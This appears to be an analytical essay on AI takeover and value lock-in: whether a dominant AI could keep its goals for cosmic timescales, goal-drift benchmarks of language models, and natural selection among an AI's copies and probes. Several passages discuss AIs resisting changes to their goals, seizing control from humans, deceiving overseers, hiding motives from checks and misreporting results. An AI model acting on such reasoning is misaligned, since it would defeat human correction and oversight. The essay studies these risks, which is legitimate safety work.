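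Finnveden and colleagues have human founders in mind and do not discuss whether lock-in would be possible after an AI had taken over against human wishes. A dominant AI would have an easier task in one respect, because it would already have its own goals, whereas human founders would have to make an AI share theirs, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But it would face a similar problem whenever it improved itself or built a new system to work for it. If nobody understood the training process that produced it, the AI might not understand itself either. It would have time to finish testing a new system before using it, though, because no competitor would force it to hurry.

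### Why past regimes fell

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Finnveden and colleagues list four causes of past instability and argue that each could disappear.

Foreign intervention is one way a regime can end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A singleton would have no neighbours to invade or unsettle it, unless it met aliens.

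Leaders also age and die, and their successors may have different goals. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An AI would not age, and with enough copies it could survive any accident. But it is unclear how much this matters, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

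New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These shifts would stop once a civilisation had invented everything important. They might stop much sooner under a dominant AI, because no invention is likely to help a powerless group enough to overthrow a ruler with an enormous lead.

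The remaining cause is rebellion from within. Coups often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. A ruler with an army of loyal machines would not depend on such people, and the rest of the population would be too weak to win.

This is a good reason not to treat history as proof that lock-in is impossible. It is much weaker evidence that lock-in would last for cosmic periods, because the list of causes is not presented as complete and even a small remaining risk matters over that much time. Suppose a regime has a 0.5 percent chance of falling each year, and the four listed causes account for 99.9 percent of that risk. With all four removed, the regime would still have a 1 in 200,000 chance of falling each year, and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a million years.

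Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would remain faithful to their goals. They are especially confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology if these threatened its values. Lasting for billions of years would require space travel and leave more time for encounters with aliens and unforeseen physical events. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20 percent fairly robust. These judgements concern only whether such a society could be built.

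### Copying without errors

Computers can store information for a very long time despite faulty parts. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and overwrite any copy that disagrees with the majority.

Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than good hardware. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year:

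3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

More copies reduce the chance very quickly:

| Copies of the bit | Chance that the majority is wrong after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| 21 | 1 in 31 quadrillion |

An AI that kept 39 copies of its data and repaired them every year could store 125 terabytes for a trillion years with a 99.4 percent chance that every bit would still be correct. If the copies went unrepaired for a century, each bit in each copy would have a 43 percent chance of being wrong, and the copies would be almost worthless. The minimum energy needed to erase the errors is less than a millionth of a joule a year at the temperature of today's background radiation.

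Better methods need far less storage. For long messages with a 1 percent error rate, information theory shows that about 9 percent extra space can make the chance of a mistake as small as one likes. A computer can also protect its calculations by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The number of machines it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

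This assumes that errors are independent. A single meteorite could destroy all 39 copies if they were in the same building, so they have to be far apart. Error correction also only ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. It would not stop an AI's goals from changing in response to a philosophical argument that the AI had processed without error.

### How small the yearly risk would have to be

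Let k be the chance each year that the AI's goals change. If k is small and stays the same, the chance that the goals last for T years is

chance of lasting = e^(−kT)

| Yearly chance of a change, k | A million years | A billion years | A trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One in a billion | 99.9% | 37% | Practically zero |
| One in a trillion | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
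| One in 10 trillion | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 90% |

For the AI's goals to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, the yearly risk k can be at most 0.105 ÷ 10¹², or about 10⁻¹³. If the universe collapsed in 20 billion years, the goals would only have to last until then, but a 90 percent chance of that would still require a yearly risk below about one in 190 billion.

Nobody could establish by testing that the yearly risk of failure is as low as 10⁻¹³. To be 95 percent confident that a yearly risk is below k, a tester has to observe about 3/k years without a failure, which for 10⁻¹³ is 30 trillion years. An AI could shorten the wait by running many copies of itself at high speed, but if they all had the same hidden flaw, and only an unusual event could trigger it, every copy might pass.

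Good design is a more promising way to reach such a low risk, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose an AI's goals can change only if three safeguards fail in the same year, and each fails in one year out of 25,000. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in 16 trillion years. But if some common cause has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of defeating all three, the total annual risk is about one in a billion, and adding more safeguards of the same kind barely reduces it. A risk as low as 10⁻¹³ therefore depends almost entirely on there being no overlooked common cause. Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they cannot rule out every possible source of drift.

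Uncertainty about k also affects the calculation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an AI could make its goals perfectly stable, and an 80 percent chance that the yearly risk would be one in a million. They should then put the chance of the goals lasting a million years at 49 percent, and a trillion years at 20 percent. Almost all of the second figure comes from the possibility of perfect stability. So someone can reasonably give a trillion-year lock-in a substantial probability without showing that k is below 10⁻¹³.

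The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, and an AI could try to reduce it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, 37 periods cover a trillion years. With a 1 percent risk of failure in each period, the chance of surviving all 37 is 0.99³⁷, or about 69 percent. If the risk were instead 1 percent in each decade, the chance of lasting a trillion years would be practically zero.

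So an AI could start without extreme stability, but it would need to achieve it eventually, because after a billion years its yearly risk would have to be about one in 70 billion. A long record of keeping its goals would not be enough to show that it had done so. Someone who starts with no idea of the risk, and knows only that an AI has kept its goals for a billion years, should by a standard rule of probability give it only about a 50 percent chance of keeping them for another billion. To justify a 99 percent chance, they would have to understand why the AI was stable.

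### Whether a rational AI would keep its goals

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual reason to think an AI would want to protect its goals. An AI that cares only about maximising its utility function will not take an action that it foresees would alter that function, because afterwards it would no longer maximise what it now cares about. Gallow finds a tendency to preserve desires even in AIs with random desires.

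Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she paints, but she chooses not to press a button that would preserve her goal overnight. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and stops. On this view she was never irrational, because she did what painting required on the first day and no longer had the goal on the second.

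The argument resembles a familiar view in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, some philosophers think that rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means to it is necessary, and not intending that means. A person who wants to speak Greek but won't study can remove the conflict by studying, no longer believing that study is necessary, or giving up the goal of speaking Greek.

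A critic in the online discussion of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapted Marian's case from the paper and thinks it shows the opposite of what the paper concludes. While Marian is deciding about the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps that goal. The critic argues that keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means, so she is irrational at the moment she decides to give it up. Southan and colleagues reply that rationality normally forbids giving up a necessary means, but not when the means is the goal itself. The critic's position seems stronger for anyone who wants the wall to be blue, rather than merely to act well on whatever goals she has at the time.

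The difference between these two kinds of wanting can be written as two ways to evaluate a plan:

value by present goals = sum over all days of (how good that day is by the goals the AI has now)

value by changing goals = sum over all days of (how good that day is by the goals the AI has on that day)

Suppose an AI wants paperclips and can make 10 a day for 100 days. After the first day, it could change itself to want cakes instead, and it would then bake 20 a day. If it evaluates plans by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 1,000 and changing it is worth 10, so it will keep it. If it evaluates each day by the goal it will have that day, changing is worth 1,990, so it will change. In the second case, it would do even better by adopting a goal that anything would satisfy.

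In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a general version of this for an agent that can make any change to itself at any time. They conclude that the ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and evaluates the future by its current utility function. In their example of what could otherwise happen, an AI meant to win at chess finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to give the highest score whatever happens. It then has no reason to play well, and only needs to stop anyone from changing the function back. The proof assumes that the agent chooses optimally, so it does not cover an AI that damages its goals by mistake.

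In his replies to critics, Southan says that the paper does not predict that AIs will abandon their goals. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. We can therefore predict that an AI would protect its goals if it judges the future by what it wants now and looks further ahead than its next action, but not that every rational AI would. Another participant in the discussion expects people to build AIs that meet these two conditions, because humans roughly meet them and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't.

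A dominant AI's goals would probably not last if it were indifferent to changes in them. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of dropping them each century, it would have about a 0.005 percent chance of keeping them for a billion years. Even an AI that valued its goals might have reason to change them if someone threatened to switch it off for having them, but nobody could make that threat to a dominant AI.

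### Goals that rest on a mistaken picture of the world

An AI might try to keep its goal and discover that the goal no longer makes sense. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an AI that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no clear boundaries, and its new description of the world may not mention them. Before it can plan, it has to work out what its old goal means in the new description. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it takes the world to consist of, and De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

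De Blanc tested a way to translate goals on a small example. An AI's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searched for the translation between the old and new models of the corridor that made their predictions about movement and sight agree as closely as possible. In the best of ten attempts, the new right-hand end corresponded to the old one, so the AI would go where most people would expect.

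The same translation gives a less obvious answer for other goals. It matches the new middle position about equally with the old second and third positions. If the AI had wanted to stand in the second position, it would now value the new second position fully and the middle one about half as much, though its original goal did not imply this. De Blanc describes his method as makeshift, and it would take too much computation for a large model of the world.

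An AI could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as the number on its paperclip counter, because a new theory of physics would not change that number. But then it might tamper with the counter instead of making paperclips.

These crises would depend on discoveries, not directly on the passage of time. If each major change in an AI's picture of the world had a 1 percent chance of altering its goals, the AI would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping its goals through ten such changes and a 37 percent chance of keeping them through a hundred. Once it had nothing fundamental left to discover, this risk would end. Most of the danger might therefore come early, and a dominant AI whose goals survived that period could be much more stable afterwards.

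### Goals spread through a learned network

Error correction would be most useful if an AI kept its goals in a separate file, because it could then learn about the world without changing the file. Today's AI systems are not built this way. They are neural networks, which store what they learn in billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody has found a separate place for goals in these networks. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values also seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If AGI is similar, new experience might sometimes change its values.

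Heylighen doubts that real agents could have realistic utility functions, and says that living things judge what is good or bad for them through many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations. An AI with values like this might have difficulty describing what it was trying to preserve. It could still store an exact copy of its whole network, which would not require describing the values inside it.

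The safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues propose rely on copies of the AI. An institution could run the original AI for important decisions, so that its judgement would not be influenced by years of other work. It could reset its working systems often, and have copies with less experience supervise those with more. To test whether the order of evidence mattered, it could give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their conclusions.

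Majority voting among copies would protect against random drift but not against an influence that affected most copies in the same way. Suppose an argument had a 60 percent chance of changing any given copy's values. If 101 copies heard it independently and voted, the changed copies would win about 98 percent of the time. An institution that feared such arguments could refuse to hear them or, in the extreme case, stop all philosophy and new technology. But an AI that stopped them too early might not learn how to leave the Earth before the sun made it uninhabitable.

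Resetting is also an incomplete solution, because the original AI must learn about a new situation before judging it, and what it has to learn may be exactly what changed its successors. After an ontological crisis, for example, an AI that knew only classical physics would need to learn quantum physics before it could work out what its goal required.

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a stock-trading simulation that scores a language model's drift from its goal, both when it buys the wrong stocks and when it fails to sell them after its goal changes. Menon, Saebo and colleagues used this simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) to test newer models. They told each model to maximise profit, then sent it news and messages urging it to reduce emissions, which it could do only by giving up profit.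 Over 30 steps, OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the seven newer systems showed almost no drift.

Many of the newer models did worse when they took over from one that had already drifted. After 30 steps of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version, the models had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch was due, most recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten steps.

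The third experiment used each model's own past decisions. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, whereas the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. These results give some support to resetting an AI to a clean state, since a record of bad decisions could mislead otherwise reliable models.

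The measurements are very weak evidence about a dominant AI. Each newer model completed ten runs of 30 steps in the first experiment. Even 300 steps without drift could not rule out a risk of 1 percent per step, and a trillion-year lock-in requires a risk of about 10⁻¹³ per year. The experiments also measured whether a model with fixed weights followed written instructions. They did not test whether years of learning would change the goals a model pursues for their own sake, or whether a much more capable system would act to prevent that.

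### Possible, likely and predictable

Three claims about lock-in need separate arguments: that it is possible, that it is likely, and that anyone could predict which goals would be locked in. The arguments for these claims differ considerably in strength.

The claim that a dominant AI's goals could stay locked in for millions of years seems well supported. Digital storage is reliable enough, the AI would have no strong enemies on Earth, and it could avoid risky changes if it cared enough about its goals. Extending the claim to a trillion years requires that no way for those goals to change has been overlooked, which nobody can show today.

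MacAskill argues that such lasting effects are also fairly likely, and soon. He calls them persistent path-dependence, meaning that events that could have gone differently affect how good the future is for much of civilisation's lifespan. He compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. He thinks events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value (how widely possible futures differ in how good they are) by about a third. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

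Several of the developments MacAskill relies on would already have happened under a dominant AI. Power would be concentrated in one place, and the ruler would not age and could probably change its own preferences precisely. His evidence that rulers would use such opportunities comes mostly from human history, such as Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars and Stalin's purges, and an AI might not share the motives behind these. He also argues more generally that remaining in power helps rulers protect whatever they value. For an AI, that argument depends on whether it judges the future by its present goals. MacAskill accepts that even a global dictator might give up power or reconsider what to value.

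Another argument for expecting eventual lock-in does not require the AI's first goals to last. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one given enough time. If the yearly chance is one in 100,000, the probability of entering one within a million years is 99.995 percent. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goals keep changing, provided that goals that would make it resist further change remain within reach, and that such goals very rarely change once the AI has them.

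None of this shows which goals a dominant AI would have. Finnveden and colleagues argue that many different values could be locked in, so the long-run outcome depends on what happens early. Careful moral reflection might, however, lead very different minds to the same conclusions, perhaps because there are objective moral truths. The outcome would then be easier to predict, but an AI could keep its original goals only by avoiding such reflection.

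A preference is more likely to be locked in if its owner wants to keep it. MacAskill gives the example of a person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and also to want to keep that preference. We could therefore expect a dominant AI that had existed for a billion years to oppose changes to its goals, but this wouldn't tell us whether it calculated pi or protected forests. If it had made many copies of itself, natural selection among them might also affect which goals survived.

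## Whether natural selection would still operate under a single dominant AI

To keep its goals for a billion years, a dominant AI would have to preserve them in every copy of itself, every system working for it and every probe it sent out. If a few copies developed slightly different goals and spread faster as a result, natural selection could slowly replace the AI's goals without the AI deciding to change them. Selection of this kind may determine the far future when many powers compete, but under a single power much depends on how the AI copies its machines and how well it checks them.

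### Three conditions and an equation

Natural selection can act on anything that meets three conditions, even if it has no genes and is not alive. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin named these conditions as variation (individuals differ from one another), heredity (later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from), and differences in reproduction (some kinds leave more successors than others). Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems can meet all three. One of his examples is web browsers, which differ from one another. Each version resembles the one before, and people install some browsers far more than others. Chrome spread so widely that Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

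The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, so the first term measures selection. Δz is the average trait value of an individual's successors minus the individual's own value, and E is the average over all individuals. The second term therefore measures changes during copying.

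Suppose an AI has 1,000 probes, and 10 of them are variants that spread faster. Let z be 1 for a variant and 0 for any other probe, so that its average is 0.01. Each ordinary probe makes 10 copies before it wears out and each variant makes 11, so the average number of copies, w̄, is 10.01. The first term is then 0.0099 ÷ 10.01, or about 0.001. If every copy is exact, the second term is zero, and the variants' share rises from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

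Now suppose that probes don't copy themselves, and each one builds its successors from a master design that the AI has stored and checked. The variants still leave more successors, but all of those successors are ordinary, so Δz is −1 for each variant. The second term is then −0.11 ÷ 10.01, or about −0.011, which outweighs the first. The variants disappear in one generation, and their faster spread has no lasting effect because their successors don't inherit it.

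### What competition would favour

Competition can take the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future and gives the rise of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

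*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways in which competition could remove what people value. Both involve uploads, which are minds copied from human brains into computers. In the first, uploads save money by hiring specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to decide how they should live. More efficient rivals gradually displace any upload that keeps doing these things for itself. The economy could end up full of machinery more intelligent than anything today, with nobody conscious left to benefit from it. In the second, the uploads stay conscious, but those who never rest, joke or play outproduce everyone else.

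The losers might survive and keep all their property, yet become a smaller and smaller part of the world as their competitors took the unclaimed resources of space. Bostrom also considers whether music and play could survive because they show off an individual's abilities, as a peacock's tail does. He doubts it, partly because software that copies itself has no mates to attract, and partly because an auditor could check its abilities using fewer resources.

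Bostrom wants to undermine the confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value just because it has done so in the past. He does not predict either outcome. He notes that human desires are currently far from what selection would favour. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Human generations are too long for selection to have caught up with changes like the arrival of sperm banks, but software could copy itself almost instantly.

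In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) works out what selection would favour among colonists spreading from star to star. In his model, a colony lands at a star, grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other stars. Colonists have different values, or values that can change. Each colony makes its own decisions, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it.

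Suppose two groups spread along a line of stars 10 light years apart at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. The first group spends 10 years at each star preparing the next launch. The second devotes half its resources to art, so it needs 20 years. The first group therefore advances one star every 30 years and the second one star every 40, which puts the first 1,000 years ahead by the hundredth star. The second group may keep the stars it already has, but it will find that the first has occupied all the stars farther along.

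The same reasoning determines how many seeds survive at the front:

successful seeds per colony = resources ÷ (cost of one seed × number launched for each survivor)

If a colony at the front had ten surviving seeds, its descendants could pull ahead by launching seeds earlier or sending them farther, even if fewer survived. Selection would favour this trade until, on average, only one seed from each colony survived. Colonists would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. Hanson calculates that if the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, a million seeds that are twice as good at surviving the journey are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

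Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists would use whatever helped them grow quickly and leave slower resources, such as most of a star's light, largely untouched. Those who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation. In the model, colonists would wait any length of time for an investment whose returns kept up with the colonisation front, and would discount returns that fell behind it. Competition would therefore determine their discount rate, whereas a single AI could have almost any discount rate.

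Hanson acknowledges that other assumptions would be reasonable. He leaves two possibilities for later work, that colonies coordinate and that slower colonists with different preferences follow the first wave and use what it left.

Hendrycks applies evolutionary reasoning to the nearer future, in which companies and armies compete using AI. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions are selfish in this sense when they kill rivals' cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies may copy it. Hendrycks expects repeated copying of this kind to favour AIs that deceive people and seek power. He expects this to happen quickly,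 since millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

All three forecasts depend on competition between parties that nobody controls. Hendrycks expects many AIs to spread gradually and thinks it unlikely that one will suddenly take over, but he accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent selection. If one AI did take over, that competition would end, at least at the level of whole civilisations.

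### Why a single power could stop it

Bostrom sees only two ways to protect traits that selection would otherwise remove. One is to stop fitter variants from appearing. Error correction can prevent random copying mistakes, but new kinds of agent can also arise when minds learn, gain abilities or exchange parts. Preventing all this might require a completely static society. The other way is to change which traits lead to success, for example by taxing the fitter variants, subsidising their competitors or banning the most dangerous types.

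A country could control evolution within its borders, for example by taxing its most productive inhabitants to support poets. But a neighbour without such a tax would grow faster, and selection would resume between the two countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep evolution under control, because it has no neighbours to overtake it.

Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent internal threats to its supremacy, so a ruler overthrown by its evolving subjects either was never a singleton in the full sense or had stopped being one. But whether an AI that had just taken control of the world would have this ability for billions of years depends on the AI, so the definition can't settle it.

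Hanson says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they compete. A dominant AI would extend coordination to the whole civilisation.

Assadi lists two alternatives to a world government. Many independent powers might coordinate strongly enough to forbid practices that help one of them but that none of them wants. Or defence might be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore competition and live as it liked. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of the three, its probability must be at least as high as the probability that all three are missing. For example, suppose someone gives a world government a 50 percent chance, strong coordination a 30 percent chance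 if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 40 percent chance if there is neither. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 21 percent

A dominant AI is a kind of world government, so this minimum falls to zero under one. The probability itself can still be above zero, because a world government has the power to stop competition but might use that power badly or not at all.

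Competition may also have shaped the AI before it took control. Assadi points out that if competition changes what the leading powers value, deciding later to stop competing does not undo the change. An AI that won a long contest between many AIs might therefore have the traits Hendrycks expects, and then preserve them. An AI that took over suddenly from inside a laboratory would have had less time to acquire them.

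In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give another reason to doubt that selection would produce selfish machines. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include breeding but draws conclusions that follow only when nobody controls who reproduces. They add that an AI could plan its own evolution, so losing human control would not necessarily mean blind selection.

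A dominant AI would control which of its copies and probes spread, however specialised they became, much as dog breeders control the breeding of sheepdogs and greyhounds. This control wouldn't guarantee any particular result, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and the outcome would depend on what the AI wanted. Competition would in some ways make the future easier to predict, because selection favours much the same traits whatever the competitors originally wanted. A dominant AI that stopped this selection would remove that basis for prediction.

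### Selection among copies and subagents

Even without rivals, a dominant AI could contain a population. It might run a billion copies of itself, or create subagents, AI systems that each handle part of its work. Hendrycks gives several reasons to want variety among them. Groups of different AI systems predict more accurately than single systems, specialists can outperform generalists, and a varied population is less likely to fail all at once, just as a disease is less likely to destroy a field planted with several kinds of seed. But Hendrycks notes that variety is less useful when the environment doesn't change.

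For selection to occur, subagents must vary and must also affect which subagents the AI makes next. Suppose the AI runs a thousand mining systems and copies the ones that report the most ore. If some systems report more than they mined, the AI will copy them too, and false reports will become more common with each round. Hendrycks makes a similar point about products, which can sell well even if they only appear useful. Deliberate breeding can therefore go wrong if the breeder selects for what it can measure instead of what it wants. A dominant AI could reduce the problem by weighing the ore itself.

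The human body is a useful comparison. Its cells all descend from one fertilised egg, and nearly all of them cooperate for decades. But a cell that starts to divide without restraint passes that trait to its daughter cells, which can grow into a tumour. Common ancestry and a shared plan are therefore not enough to prevent selection. The body also needs ways to detect and destroy defective cells, and these sometimes fail.

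An AI could keep variants rare without catching every one. If a variant makes 10 percent more copies than normal, and the AI finds and destroys one variant in ten each generation, the variants multiply by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 relative to the rest, so their share falls. If copying mistakes create such a variant once in a billion copies, variants level off at about one in ten million machines. The AI has to destroy a larger share of variants that copy faster, such as more than half in each generation if they make twice as many copies as normal.

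Checks also favour variants that are hard to detect. Boudry and Friederich discuss the worry that an intelligent system might learn what its breeders are looking for and hide its real motives. They reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so deception cannot explain how selfishness first arose. That seems right about the origin of selfishness, but an accident of training could produce the first few selfish systems. If they could pass on both their goals and their skill at hiding them, selection would make such systems more common. Bostrom similarly warns that preventing new variants is useless if the original population already contains some.

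A dominant AI might be better able than human breeders to prevent this, since it could compare each copy's memory with the original. Such comparisons would be least effective for subagents that had to learn a lot on their own, because useful learning would also change their memories, and the AI would have to judge which differences were harmful.

### How many generations it would take

Selection takes time, and for machines the best measure of that time is the number of generations. Suppose again that a variant makes up 1 percent of an AI's probes and makes 10 percent more copies per generation. For every ordinary probe there is initially 1/99 of a variant, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After three generations it is

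(1/99) × 1.1³ ≈ 0.0134

which means that variants make up only about 1.3 percent of the probes. They reach half when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which takes about 48 generations.

| Extra copies the variant makes per generation | Share after 3 generations | Generations until it reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.003% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 1.03% | 460 |
| 10% | 1.3% | 48 |
| 100% | 7.5% | 7 |

The variant would have to make about 4.6 times as many copies as an ordinary probe to reach half of the population in three generations. A variant that started out much rarer would need longer, but not in proportion. With a 10 percent advantage, a variant that started as one probe in a trillion would reach half in about 290 generations.

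Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, in which probes fly directly from the solar system to each reachable galaxy, needs only two or three generations of machines to reach nearly every star. With so few generations, a modest advantage would make hardly any difference while the AI was spreading. A faster variant would also have few places left to take, because the AI would already have sent a probe to every reachable galaxy.

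Hanson's colonists travel in much shorter steps. The farthest stars in the Milky Way are about 75,000 light years away, so reaching them in steps of 10 light years would take 7,500 generations. That is enough for a variant with a 0.1 percent advantage to grow from 1 percent of the population to more than half. Sandberg calls this the main difference between the two models, but adds that the long-range plan does not aim for maximum speed, so competition inside a civilisation might lead it to spread differently.

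The figure of two or three generations also counts journeys, and machines may copy themselves many times between journeys. A single replicator would need 31 rounds of copying to make 1.5 billion probes by repeated doubling. Populating a galaxy of 100 billion stars in the same way would take another 37, for a total of 68, compared with 48 in the example. An AI could avoid this by building all its probes in factories that work from one master design, so how it manufactures its probes may matter as much as how far they travel.

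Selection would continue after the AI had settled every star. If its machines wore out and copied themselves every thousand years, a million generations would pass in a billion years. A variant with an advantage of 0.001 percent would grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 460,000 generations. Assadi makes the related point that rapid technological progress keeps changing which practices are advantageous, so selection has little time to favour any one of them. This protection would end if progress stopped. Over very long periods, a dominant AI could not rely on having few generations to limit selection and would need reliable checks or a master design.

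To control distant settlers, Bostrom proposes giving every probe a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. These laws would require probes to give all their offspring the same desire, and to make the checks on this stricter as technology improved. The second requirement matters because even a small constant risk accumulates. If each generation had a 0.1 percent chance of losing the desire to obey, a line of descent would have only about a 0.06 percent chance of keeping it for 7,500 generations. If the risk started at 0.1 percent and halved with each generation, the total risk would stay below 0.2 percent however many generations followed. Bostrom also suggests that the singleton could delay distant settlement until it had developed reliable ways to control its probes.

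### Whether a singleton would decay

Some critics think that no singleton could prevent natural selection for long. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that a ruler of the whole world would need specialised parts, whose interests would come to conflict even if they shared ultimate values. In human states, for example, armies and intelligence agencies compete for money and influence. An outside enemy can force such groups to cooperate, but a singleton has none. Its parts would eventually fight, and the fighting would destroy any values that did not help them win.

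If parts of an AI could use the resources they won to make more parts like themselves, all three conditions for selection would hold. But the historical evidence comes from human organisations, whose members have their own needs and ambitions, whereas an AI might be able to build parts that had no stake in their own growth. Palladium also appeals to mathematical theorems, such as Gödel's, that limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but these do not show that a system will behave unreliably. A bank's computers can keep correct accounts for years without proving their own consistency.

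A related objection is that a singleton could hold itself together only by suppressing novelty, and would then stagnate until an unexpected problem destroyed it. Bostrom accepts that a world without experiments would be undesirable, but he thinks a singleton could allow them and step in later if one turned out badly. The danger also depends on how much remains unknown. An AI with a nearly complete understanding of physics and no rivals would meet fewer surprises than any empire in history, although it could not rule them out.

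Other critics accept that a dominant AI could survive but doubt that it would keep a goal such as making paperclips. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that an AI that wasted nothing on paperclips would be better at surviving and would displace the others, then break up into competing AIs once it was the only one left. The essay compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the slightest disturbance will eventually make the pencil fall.

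The waste matters only if a competitor can take advantage of it. An AI that spends 10 percent of its output on paperclips might grow about 10 percent more slowly than one that makes none, but if it is the only AI, no other AI can overtake it. The comparison with a pencil also leaves out correction. Nothing pushes a falling pencil back up, but an AI that destroys variants faster than they multiply pushes its population back towards the original goal.

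*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* admits that an AI with a simple goal might win control and lock that goal in, and regards this as the strongest objection to its view. It replies that keeping control would still be very hard. The AI would have to repair itself, supervise its descendants and prepare for threats it did not fully understand, all of which would reward greater intelligence. It would also have to translate its goal after every ontological crisis, when the concepts it used to understand the world changed.

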